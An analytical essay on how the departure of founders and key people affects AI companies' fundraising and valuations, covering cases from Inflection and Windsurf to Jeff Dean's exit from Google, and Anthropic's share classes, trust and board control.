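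In June, a group including Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, invested a reported $80 million in Stability AI under a new chief executive, Prem Akkaraju. Suppliers reportedly forgave about $100 million of debt and released the company from another $300 million of future commitments. This looks like the pattern Ewens and Marx found, in which investors replace a founder and the company does better. But the suppliers gave up five times as much as the new investors put in, and nobody knows whether the group would have invested under Mostaque if suppliers had granted the same relief.

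Stability may have lost more when its researchers left than when Mostaque did. Robin Rombach, who had led the work on Stable Diffusion, left with several colleagues shortly before Mostaque. They founded Black Forest Labs, which raised $31 million that August and was valued at $3.25 billion in December 2025, more than three times Stability's peak valuation.

Safe Superintelligence lost its chief executive, Daniel Gross, without any sign of a crisis. Ilya Sutskever founded the company with Gross and Daniel Levy in 2024, after leaving OpenAI, and it raised $1 billion that year. By April 2025 investors reportedly valued it at $32 billion, although it had no product. Meta tried to buy the company, failed, and recruited Gross instead. Sutskever replaced him as chief executive and said in a November 2025 interview that nobody else from the company had gone to Meta.

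No funding round was pending when Gross left, so there is no share price from which to judge his importance. Although he was chief executive, the key person was probably Sutskever, who stayed and whose scientific record investors had backed. Losing Sutskever would be more serious, because the company had no customers or published models that would keep their value without him.

Elon Musk started xAI in 2023 with eleven others, all of whom had reportedly left by the end of March 2026. The company raised $20 billion in January 2026, at a reported valuation of about $230 billion, and SpaceX bought it on 2 February at a valuation of $250 billion. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba resigned about a week later, by which point six of the twelve founders had left. The departing founders gave reasons ranging from illness to starting new companies, and Musk said he was rebuilding xAI because it had not been built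 right the first time.

The sale price is weak evidence of what those founders were worth, because Musk ran both companies, SpaceX paid in its own shares, and the last wave of exits came after the terms were fixed. Outside investors did pay $75 billion for shares in SpaceX's June listing, knowing that the co-founders had left, but they were also buying a rocket and satellite business led by Musk. The case shows that investors do not desert every AI company whose technical founders leave, though companies run by Musk may be an exception.

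### License-and-hire deals

In the cases above, the company losing its people usually got nothing for them. In a license-and-hire deal, the larger company hires the people it wants and also pays the start-up for a license, usually a non-exclusive one. The start-up agrees not to sue over the hiring. It remains a separate company with the same shareholders, and passes some or all of the payment on to them.

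If the larger company had bought the start-up outright, it would have taken on the start-up's debts and lawsuits, along with staff it didn't want, and competition authorities might have spent months reviewing the merger. It could also have hired the founders and paid their old company nothing, which is the threat central to Hart and Moore's theory. Paying is safer because a start-up that lost its founders might sue over trade secrets. The founders also have a reason to insist on payment, since they may want money from the same investors again.

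#### Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman. The company built a chatbot called Pi. In June 2023 it raised $1.3 billion at a $4 billion valuation from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees.

According to press reports, Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million, of which about $620 million was for the licence and $30 million was for a promise not to sue over the hiring. The total was 16% of Inflection's valuation nine months earlier. Investors still reportedly expected to profit. Those who had put $225 million into the first round were to get 1.5 times their money, and those in the second round were to get 1.1 times.

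At those rates the investors would receive almost $1.8 billion, nearly three times what Microsoft paid, so Microsoft's payment alone would not have covered the returns. Unspent cash could have covered part of the gap, and Microsoft and Nvidia may have accepted different terms from the other investors. Either way, a company can lose most of its value on paper while its investors recover their money, because preferred shares usually entitle them to be paid before common shareholders.

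Microsoft gave the people it hired new pay packages. Those who stayed, and any former employees with shares, depended on what was left after investors were paid. Inflection appointed a new chief executive, Sean White, and shifted from its chatbot to selling AI to businesses. That September, Britain's competition authority decided that hiring the team counted as a merger, then cleared it. Structuring a deal this way may therefore save time, but it does not always avoid review.

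#### Character.AI, Adept and Windsurf

Google paid far more for Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. In August 2024 it hired the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and about 30 of the 130 staff, for a reported $2.7 billion. The company had last been valued at $1 billion, and investors received about two and a half times that valuation for their shares. The remaining employees kept the company. Shazeer had been one of Google's best-known researchers before he left in 2021, and Google evidently valued his return at more than investors had valued the whole start-up. A key person's exit can therefore make shareholders richer if the person is worth more to a rival and the rival has to share that gain with the shareholders.

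Adept's investors did worse. Amazon hired Adept's chief executive, David Luan, and much of the team in June 2024, and reportedly paid about $330 million for a licence, less than the $414 million investors had put in. Adept said its original plan would have required devoting a lot of attention to raising money for its models. The trouble with fundraising came before Luan's departure and helped to cause it, so Adept is not an example of a company that lost its funding because it lost its founder.

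OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf, which made an AI tool for programmers, for about $3 billion, but its exclusive right to negotiate expired in July 2025. Google immediately hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, and about 40 others in a $2.4 billion deal. Roughly half of that reportedly went to investors and half to pay for the new hires. About 200 employees stayed behind, and many of them received little or nothing for their shares.

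Three days later another start-up, Cognition, bought what was left for a reported $250 million and gave every remaining employee a share of the proceeds. More than 90% of the two deals' combined $2.65 billion went on the founders, the chosen researchers and a non-exclusive licence, and the rest went on the product, the brand, the customers and the other employees. This split overstates the founders' part, because about $1.2 billion of Google's money was pay for future work. Without that money, the proportions are about 83% and 17%. Few other cases come so close to giving separate prices for a company's leading people and for the company without them.

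### When the money follows the person

Investors can also fund the person who leaves, as they did with Murati, Sutskever, Rombach and, most recently, Jeff Dean. Dean joined Google in 1999 as about its thirtieth employee, helped build the systems that run its search engine, and became its chief scientist. On 5 August 2026 Google announced that he was leaving with three long-time colleagues, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. On 2 December their company, Discovery Loop, announced $1.2 billion in seed funding, according to BNN Bloomberg (2026).

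Discovery Loop wants to build AI that runs scientific experiments, according to *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had 43 employees, so the $1.2 billion round came to about $28 million per employee. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the round, and more than 200 individuals, many of them scientists, also invested (Faisal, 2026). Discovery Loop didn't disclose its valuation.

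Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by more than 5% during the day the departure was announced and closed 4.03% lower, a loss of about $180 billion in market value, according to 凤凰网's *只失业了一秒钟！离开谷歌后，“AI教父”创业了* (2026). That is about 150 times what Discovery Loop raised. If Discovery Loop sold a fifth of itself, as start-ups at this stage often do, it was worth about $6 billion, or 3% of Alphabet's loss.

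Dean may have been worth far more inside Google than outside it, since Google has computers, data and billions of users that a start-up can't match. But the 4% doesn't establish this, because it is a raw return that includes whatever the market did that day. The headline of SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026) indicates that Google also moved Demis Hassabis, a founder of its DeepMind laboratory, to a new role in the same announcement. Investors who sold may have worried more about the reorganisation, or about four senior people leaving at once, than about Dean.

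Google did not lose him completely. Its chief executive reportedly tried several times to keep the group, and when that failed, Google agreed to supply computing power and do joint research, 凤凰网 reports. Alphabet then invested in the seed round. For a company that can afford it, this is a way to insure against a key person's exit. If Discovery Loop succeeds, Alphabet will own part of it and probably sell it a good deal of computing power. A start-up that loses its chief scientist usually can't do the same.

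### Exits below the chief executive at OpenAI

OpenAI has lost many senior people while raising record sums. The best test of whether such departures affect fundraising came on 25 September 2024, when Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, announced her resignation. Within hours, Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice-president of research, announced theirs. OpenAI was close to completing a funding round that press reports put at about $6.5 billion, at a pre-money valuation of $150 billion.

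A week later OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion at the same price, a post-money valuation of $157 billion. Investors had a chance to withdraw or ask for a discount after three of the company's research leaders left, but neither the amount nor the valuation suggests that they did. They may have won better terms that weren't disclosed. They also couldn't have known that Murati would soon hire about 20 of OpenAI's staff, so the price didn't account for that loss.

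Zoph left both OpenAI and Thinking Machines while each was raising money, which makes the two cases unusually easy to compare. OpenAI's round closed on schedule, while Thinking Machines' fell apart. His abilities can't have changed much in the sixteen months between the two departures, but the companies were very different. OpenAI had well over a thousand employees, a product with hundreds of millions of users and a chief executive whom investors wanted to back. Thinking Machines had one product and was asking investors to value it mostly on what its founding team would do next. How much investors care about one person leaving seems to depend heavily on what the company would have left.

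The same thing happened on a smaller scale in 2026. Brad Lightcap, who had built much of OpenAI's business side, announced in August that he was leaving. In November investors wired the $11 billion that Deutscher reported, at a valuation almost 50% higher than in the March round. The two events were three months apart, and OpenAI accepted less than it had asked for, so this case adds only a little to the evidence from 2024.

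### The cases side by side

| Company | Who left, and why | Funding or sale pending | What happened to the money | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, 2025–26 | Four of six co-founders, mostly to rivals; chief executive stayed | Up to $5 billion at $50 billion or more | Round failed; $5 billion sought a year later at $40 billion pre-money, not known to have closed | First models, revenue, Nvidia deal |
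| Stability AI, 2024 | Founder and chief executive, under pressure from investors | Short of cash | About $80 million three months later | New chief executive; some $400 million of debts and commitments cancelled |
| Safe Superintelligence, 2025 | Chief executive, hired by Meta | None known | No price to compare | Better-known co-founder took over |
| xAI, 2024–26 | All co-founders except Musk, for various reasons | Sale to SpaceX | $250 billion, paid in SpaceX shares | Musk on both sides of the sale; SpaceX then listed |
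| Inflection, 2024 | Chief executive and most staff, hired by Microsoft | None known | About $650 million, against a $4 billion valuation | Company changed its business |
| Character.AI, 2024 | Both founders and about 30 staff, hired by Google | Talks with possible partners | About $2.7 billion, against a $1 billion valuation | Remaining staff kept the company |
| Adept, 2024 | Chief executive and much of the team, hired by Amazon | Needed money to train models | About $330 million, against $414 million invested | Gave up training its own large models |
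| Windsurf, 2025 | Chief executive and about 40 staff, hired by Google | $3 billion sale to OpenAI, which lapsed | $2.4 billion from Google, then about $250 million from Cognition | Rest of the company sold within days |
| Google, 2026 | Chief scientist and three colleagues, to start a company | None needed | Alphabet's shares fell 4%; the new company raised $1.2 billion | Wider reshuffle the same day |
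| OpenAI, 2024 | Three senior technical leaders resigned; chief executive stayed | About $6.5 billion at $150 billion pre-money | $6.6 billion a week later at the same price | Very little in one week |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Former chief operating officer resigned; chief executive stayed | Round sought at $1.4 trillion or more | $11 billion, later $15 billion, at $1.25 trillion | Three months of growth and bargaining |

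Only two cases come close to testing how investors react when people leave during a funding round. At OpenAI in 2024, the departures had no visible effect on the round. At Thinking Machines, the round failed, but the reasons cannot be separated. The chief executive stayed in both cases. When a chief executive did leave, usually either another company was paying for the move or the start-up was already in trouble.

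The cases also aren't a fair sample, because the press tends to report dramatic departures. Suppose 40 founders leave AI start-ups in a year, and 10 of those exits seriously hurt the company's fundraising. If journalists cover eight of the 10 damaging exits and only three of the 30 harmless ones, 73% of the reported exits did damage, compared with 25% of all exits.

There is also a bias the other way, because failures often go unreported. Start-ups seldom announce that they failed to raise money, and the collapse of the $50 billion round became public only because people talked to reporters. A company that quietly shuts down a year after its chief scientist leaves may never appear in such a table. Measuring how often a departure causes an AI company to lose funding would require listing every company that raised, say, $100 million in a given year and following all of their founders, including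 those whose exits nobody wrote about.

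## What prospectuses, contracts and share classes say about key persons

A private company doesn't have to tell the public how much it depends on one person. But to sell shares to the American public, it must publish a prospectus that lists risk factors, the main things that could make the shares a bad investment. If the prospectus leaves out something important, buyers who lose money can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sold the shares.

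Companies' lawyers include almost every risk they can think of, because they can add a warning for free, while omitting one could cost billions. Anthropic's prospectus ran to roughly 300 pages, about 94 of them on risks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mowshowitz, who read it closely, calls such filings mostly repetitive boilerplate, but says some parts matter.

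Nearly every technology company warns that it depends on its senior managers, so investors learn very little from the warning about how large the dependence is. Suppose 95% of companies that depend heavily on a founder include the warning, as do 90% of companies that don't. An investor who initially saw a 50% chance that a company depended heavily on its founder would raise that estimate to only about 51% after reading the warning.

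Risk factors mainly show what a company will admit. Directors who have signed a statement that the business relies on a named person can't easily deny later that they believed it. The useful parts are specifics such as the person's name, whether the company has insured them, and what happens to control of the company if they go.

### SpaceX and Elon Musk

SpaceX stated in its May 2026 prospectus that it was "highly dependent" on Elon Musk and had no key-person insurance on him. Tesla, which Musk also runs, used the same two words about him in its 2010 prospectus. The phrase is therefore partly boilerplate, although SpaceX still had to judge that it was true.

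Musk can't work full-time for both companies. If both depend on him, they must depend on something that doesn't need his full attention, such as a few large decisions or his ability to attract money and staff. That kind of dependence is hard to reduce by hiring more managers.

SOC Investment Group, which works with union-sponsored pension funds, complained that SpaceX's filing left out the departures of xAI's co-founders. Bloomberg Government reported the complaint before the listing. By then, all the co-founders except Musk had reportedly left.

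The complaint points to a weakness in risk factors, since a company can warn that important people may leave without mentioning that some already have. American courts have sometimes found it misleading to describe something as a possibility when it has already happened. SpaceX could reply that newspapers had reported the exits, so investors could take them into account anyway. Professional investors probably did, but a small investor who relied on the prospectus would have learned that SpaceX needed Musk and not that he had lost the rest of xAI's founding team.

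### What Anthropic admits

Nolan counts Dario Amodei's reputation among the most striking risks in Anthropic's prospectus, along with human extinction and a dispute with the Pentagon. The usual key-person warning is about a chief executive leaving, but one with a damaged reputation can also hurt the company by staying, so Anthropic's investors are exposed to both risks.

The Pentagon dispute shows how hard it can be to separate a chief executive from company policy. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow all lawful uses, including mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could harm its reputation and make customers delay purchases. Replacing Dario Amodei, its chief executive, might settle the matter and raise the share price if officials object mainly to him,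 but would achieve little if they object to the policy and his successor keeps it.

Anthropic comes closest to calling its founders irreplaceable when it explains why they should control so many votes. It describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a Reuters report carried in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). The company had reason to stress their importance because it was defending an unusual privilege. But it has also planned for their absence. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, describes rules for a business that Anthropic expects to outlast its founders.

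Anthropic's legal definition of a founder also leaves out Ben Mann, who may matter to the business. He has worked there since its founding in January 2021 and co-leads Anthropic Labs, its experimental arm. According to Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, the company still considers it fair to call him a co-founder, but he has no say over the founders' votes. Anthropic could lose research and staff if he left, without any change in who controls it.

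### Five kinds of shares

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate voting rights from economic rights more completely than usual. These are each class's main rights, as described by Anthropic and by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
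| E | Employees other than the founders | On certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by seven founders, which holds a single share | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a single share | Elects and removes most directors | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, chooses four of the company's seven directors. The founders, who hold 50.1% of the vote, choose the other three and decide most other shareholder votes. Anthropic tells buyers of its Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

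The seven founders are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of them directs the Class F share's votes. If they can't reach a majority, those votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if six founders were divided three to three and public Class A shareholders voted 70% in favour of a proposal, 70% of the Class F votes would also count in favour.

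The founders had no extra votes before the listing. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cites people familiar with the plan as saying that the extra votes were meant to protect the founders from pressure by outside shareholders. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg. At the listing price of $83, each holding was worth about $20 billion, and the seven together made up roughly 9% of the company. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company and just over half of the general vote.

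### Who could dismiss Dario Amodei

The board, not the shareholders, decides whether Amodei remains chief executive, so the founders' 50.1% does not protect his job. The trust's four directors are a majority of the board and could dismiss him even if all seven founders objected. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them with others who were willing.

Vacancies can change who has the votes to dismiss a chief executive. When *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the board in early October, one of the trust's four seats had been empty since May. To dismiss the chief executive, the trust's three directors would have needed a fourth vote from the Amodeis or from the director elected by earlier investors. The chief executive could break ties except where he had a conflict of interest, which a vote on his own dismissal presumably creates. The trustees could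 also have filled the empty seat before a vote. At OpenAI in 2023, by contrast, vacancies made it possible for the directors to dismiss Altman.

If the board dismissed Amodei as chief executive, the other founders could keep him on as a director, because he holds one of the three board seats that the founders' share controls. Ya Libnan reports that a founder can lose their place in the founders' group by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". If that is right, a founder dismissed without cause could keep their vote, and the parties might spend months arguing over whether the board had cause.

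In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's founders can also overrule the trust if the employees side with them. OpenAI's staff had no vote in 2023, so they had to threaten to resign. Anthropic's employees have a formal role, which might let them resist a decision without leaving. But a board can dismiss someone in an afternoon, and a vote of several thousand people takes longer to organise. Until it was over, customers and lenders would not know who would be in charge.

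A walkout by the founders would weaken their own position, because the Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the group for 90 days. This table shows the effect of the departures, assuming nobody replaces those who leave.

| Founders left in the group | Needed to direct the founders' share | Who decides the three seats outside the trust's control |
|---|---|---|
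| Seven | Four | The founders |
| Six | Four | The founders, or the public if they split evenly |
| Three, after four departures | Two | The founders |
| Two, after five departures | Two, for up to 90 days | The founders, or the public if they disagree |
| Two, after 90 days | The share no longer exists | Class A shareholders |

In every row, the trust's directors can dismiss the chief executive, but the founders' departures change who can resist them. After four founders have left, any two of the remaining three control half the vote, so the Amodei siblings would control half by themselves if both remained. After five departures and 90 days, nobody can resist the directors, and Mowshowitz concludes that the trust would then run the company.

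Public shareholders would gain less from this than the table might suggest. KSL reports that once the founders' share is gone, the board divides into three groups that serve three-year terms. Shareholders who wanted a new chief executive could usually replace only some of the directors each year. Because the trust would still choose most of the board, they would have to persuade the trust's directors.

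The founders' group may never fall below three members. Ya Libnan describes the rule as counting "co-founders or their successors", and Dina reports that the founders can name confidential, ranked successors. If successors keep replacing departing founders, the founders' share could outlast all the founders. Investors wouldn't know in advance who would inherit the votes. They also wouldn't learn who would run the company, because a successor in the founders' group doesn't automatically become chief executive.

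### How independent the trust is

All of this depends on whether the trustees would act against the founders. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Bernanke, at least, has little need for Anthropic's approval. But the founders helped select the first trustees. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, calling the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

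Press accounts differ on how much power the trust has. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under the prospectus, the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. Both accounts can be right if the trust acts through the directors it chooses. Loops adds that Anthropic must notify the trust before certain large transactions, which would give those directors time to block them.

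The trustees elect their own successors. The agreement that governs the trust was not public in early October, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it contained a procedure for replacing a chief executive. Like OpenAI's directors in 2023, the trustees lack direct knowledge of the company's daily work. They would have to rely on managers who report to the person the trustees might want to remove.

Daniela Amodei, the sister of chief executive Dario Amodei, is Anthropic's president, chairs its board and sits on its nominating and governance committee. Such committees often plan for the chief executive's succession. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". Daniela Amodei would be well placed to keep the company steady if her brother fell ill, but directors who wanted to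 dismiss him would have to work around her or ask her to stand aside.

### Contracts that respond to a departure

Voting rights determine who can remove a key person, and contracts can set the financial consequences of the departure. The clearest examples are in investment funds, whose investors promise money in advance and hand it over as the managers find investments. A key-person clause lets the investors stop contributing if the named managers leave.

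Suppose investors have promised a fund $500 million and it has spent $200 million when both named partners resign. The fund has to stop making new investments, and its investors can hold back the other $300 million until they approve replacements. This arrangement works well because the investors were paying for the partners' judgement and still have most of their money.

A key-person clause that makes funding conditional on the founder's presence protects only the money an investor has not yet paid. If an investor agrees to give an AI company $1 billion in four equal payments and the founder leaves after the second, the investor can withhold the remaining $500 million. But the company may already have committed the full $1 billion to a supplier of computing power. The clause then shifts part of the loss from the investor to the supplier, the staff and earlier shareholders. A company that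 expects this can't safely sign long contracts.

Lenders can also tie a loan to a person. Tesla disclosed in its 2010 prospectus that it would default on a loan of up to $465 million from the US Department of Energy if Musk and related shareholders sold more than 35% of their shares before a set date. The condition applied to Musk's ownership rather than his job, but it still made one of the government's rights depend on his commitment to the company.

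Such clauses can make the danger worse. Suppose a company would be worth $10 billion with its founder and $9 billion without. It has $500 million in cash and owes $2 billion, which the lender can reclaim if the founder leaves. Without the clause, the founder's exit would cost shareholders $1 billion. With it, the company might also have to sell its computers to repay the loan. The founder can then demand more pay for staying, as Hart and Moore's theory predicts, because leaving would cost shareholders more.

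A lender might waive the clause for a fee, since it would usually rather collect interest than see the borrower fail. The clause also poses little risk to a company with plenty of cash. *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $6.2 billion of debt when it listed. It could repay all of that from the $131 billion it held in June. A new laboratory that borrowed to buy chips would be at much greater risk.

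Anthropic's founders' share resembles a key-person clause. An ordinary clause gives investors a right when a named person leaves, and under the founders' share, public shareholders gain votes if five founders leave. The rule also encourages founders to stay, because a founder who quits gives up their part in controlling the company. This may be a stronger incentive than pay. Dario Amodei earned nearly $18 million in 2025, mostly in stock and options, less than a thousandth of what his existing shares were worth at the listing.

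#### The days before a sale closes

Even in a stock market listing, a chief executive's departure in the short period between pricing and payment could affect the money raised. Anthropic (2026) set its price on 18 November and expected to receive the proceeds on 20 November, subject to the usual conditions. Banks that sell new shares normally reserve the right to withdraw if something seriously damages the company before payment. Whether a chief executive's exit would qualify depends on the contract's wording, and the banks would have to weigh $81.3 billion in orders against the risk of lawsuits from buyers.

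A smaller sum remained at risk for longer. Anthropic gave the banks 30 days to buy up to 147 million more shares at the offer price of $83, worth about $12.2 billion. Banks use such an option when the shares trade above the offer price. If Amodei had left in the first few days and the shares had fallen below $83, the banks would have had no reason to use any remaining part of the option, and Anthropic would not have received that money. The loss would have been small for a company that had just raised $79.4 billion, but this is one of the few cases in which a departure's effect on fundraising would have a definite upper limit.

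### Vesting and non-competes

Vesting, under which founders earn their shares by staying, can help a company pay for a replacement. A founder with eight million shares that vest evenly over four years has earned three million after eighteen months. If the founder quits then, the company recovers the other five million and can offer them to a successor.

Founders have less financial reason to stay as their shares vest. Someone who started at Anthropic in January 2021 on a four-year schedule would have been fully vested by January 2025. A rival can also compensate a newer founder for forfeited shares. Some of Thinking Machines' co-founders left within about a year of its launch, when they would have forfeited most of their shares under a usual schedule. Companies can grant new shares with a new vesting schedule, but founders who already have billions may not care much about more.

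California, where most of the leading AI companies are based, voids almost all non-compete agreements. Since 2024, it has also barred employers from enforcing those that workers signed in other states. A chief scientist can therefore resign and join a rival the next day, as long as they don't take confidential information. The company can sue over stolen trade secrets, but not over the loss of the scientist's general skills or their team's loyalty.

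As an exception, a founder who sells their company can validly promise not to compete with the buyer. This gives an acquirer some protection that ordinary investors lack, because buying new shares doesn't count as buying the founder's business.

Free movement also makes replacements easier to find. If Ewens and Marx are right, start-ups benefit when they can hire experienced executives from other companies. When Thinking Machines lost its chief technology officer to OpenAI, it promoted Soumith Chintala, whom it had recently hired from Meta. So California's law probably makes departures more frequent but each one less harmful, at least for companies that can afford to recruit.

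### Why insurance covers so little

Key-person insurance pays a company if a named individual dies or becomes disabled, but not if the person resigns, joins a competitor or loses a dispute with the board. Those events have caused the most trouble at AI companies.

The price of key-person insurance is easy to estimate. If a founder has a 0.2% chance of dying in a given year and the company wants $100 million of cover, the expected payout is $200,000 a year, and the insurer would charge somewhat more. That may be a good bargain for a start-up with one irreplaceable person, because the payout could cover a year's wages while the directors looked for a successor.

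Frontier AI companies are too large for key-person insurance to help much. Ortutay put SpaceX's value at about $1.9 trillion in November, so a 10% fall would be $190 billion. The largest life insurance policies pay a few hundred million dollars, which is less than a day's change in SpaceX's market value. SpaceX's lack of insurance on Musk therefore doesn't show that the company thinks it could easily manage without him.

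Key-person insurance is more informative at smaller companies, because a company that pays for a policy probably believes it would suffer a loss without the insured person. Israelsen and Yonker (2017), in *Key Human Capital*, used disclosures of these policies to identify listed firms that depended on particular people. These firms tended to be smaller and younger than others, which fits the evidence from sudden deaths and from start-ups. But some firms may insure a manager only because a lender insists, and the method misses giant companies such as SpaceX. It is therefore better suited to finding key persons at ordinary firms than to ranking frontier AI companies.

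### The argument over founder control

Founder control is now common among companies that list. In 2025, 41% of American listings involved more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, cited by Lichtenberg. Of the 31 technology companies that listed, 15 had more than one class.

Investors who accept founder control argue that it prevents impatient shareholders from removing someone whose plans take years to produce results. Ritter's figures give this argument some support. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one class of shares have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points.

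These results don't establish that founder control caused the difference. Founders with stronger businesses can more easily insist on keeping the votes, because investors want the shares anyway. Three years is also too short to reveal the main danger, that a good founder becomes a bad one and can't be replaced. Jenter and colleagues found that shares rose by 7% on average when an old founder died suddenly, which suggests that some had stayed too long.

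The critics' concern is clearest at a company with one dominant founder. Murati's vote at Thinking Machines outweighs the other directors', so they can't dismiss her. Meta, whose founder Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, resisted shareholder activists on children's safety for years. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle the matter, according to Ya Libnan. Shareholders with more power might have forced a change earlier, but they might also have ignored the issue while profits were rising. Most Meta shareholders have done very well under Zuckerberg.

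Anthropic divides control among seven people and lets a separate body choose most directors. Its board could remove a failing chief executive, which Murati's board could not do. This answers the strongest objection to founder control, but it exposes investors to a risk that founder control usually prevents. A small group of people with no financial stake can dismiss a popular founder, as OpenAI's board did in 2023.

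Jesse Fried, a corporate law scholar, objects to the second kind of arrangement. He told Fortune (2026) that members of Ben & Jerry's independent board could do whatever they wanted, "no matter how much damage it would inflict on ...", which then owned the ice-cream maker. Fried thought OpenAI had repeated the mistake. Public shareholders can't vote out Anthropic's trustees either.

One reply is that trustees could do little to protect the public benefit if investors could remove them. Another is that Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' interests against the public benefit, whereas OpenAI's directors in 2023 had no duty to consider investors' interests. The trust has also chosen directors with long experience of large companies, including Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. They are more likely than OpenAI's old board to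 prepare a successor and consult major customers before acting. But experience doesn't guarantee that they would, and they would need secrecy just as much as OpenAI's board did.

Founders who own little of the company also bear little of the loss if they protect a colleague who performs poorly. If keeping a poor chief executive cost Anthropic a tenth of its value, or $150 billion, the seven founders would together lose about $14 billion. Once they have given away the pledged 80% of their equity, they would lose less than $3 billion, and the charities that received it would lose about $11 billion. Shleifer and Vishny's theory relies on managers' own losses to restrain them. The pledge reduces those losses without reducing the founders' votes, although the founders may care a great deal about the charities.

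Investors nevertheless bought the shares knowing about the control structure. Anthropic priced its listing at $83, above its initial range of $70 to $78, and Ortutay reports strong demand even though Nvidia had just lost its founder. The price suggests that investors thought the business was worth the risk. It can't be used to measure how large a discount they applied for the control structure, because there is no price for the same company with ordinary shares to compare it with.

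Nvidia faced the same problem with a single class of voting shares. Jensen Huang owned only a few per cent of them, so he couldn't outvote other shareholders when the scandal broke, and he was gone within weeks. *It's a Really, Really Bad Day for Nvidia* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a former Nvidia executive as saying that Huang's interim successor, Colette Kress, had "a keen sense for how Jensen thinks". Kress had worked there since 2013, which made her appointment less frightening than a stranger's would have been.

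Anthropic's board could act as quickly, provided the trust's directors agreed with one another. Public shareholders would have less influence over whether it did. They could sell their shares or refuse to buy new ones when the company next needed money, but Anthropic has enough cash to withstand that pressure for a long time. Ortutay reports that it has to spend $70 billion on computing in the year after the listing, and its June cash plus the proceeds of the listing would cover about three years at that rate. The founders and trustees therefore have time to resolve a dispute over the chief executive before investors could force them to. This protects the company from a panic but also lets a bad decision last longer.
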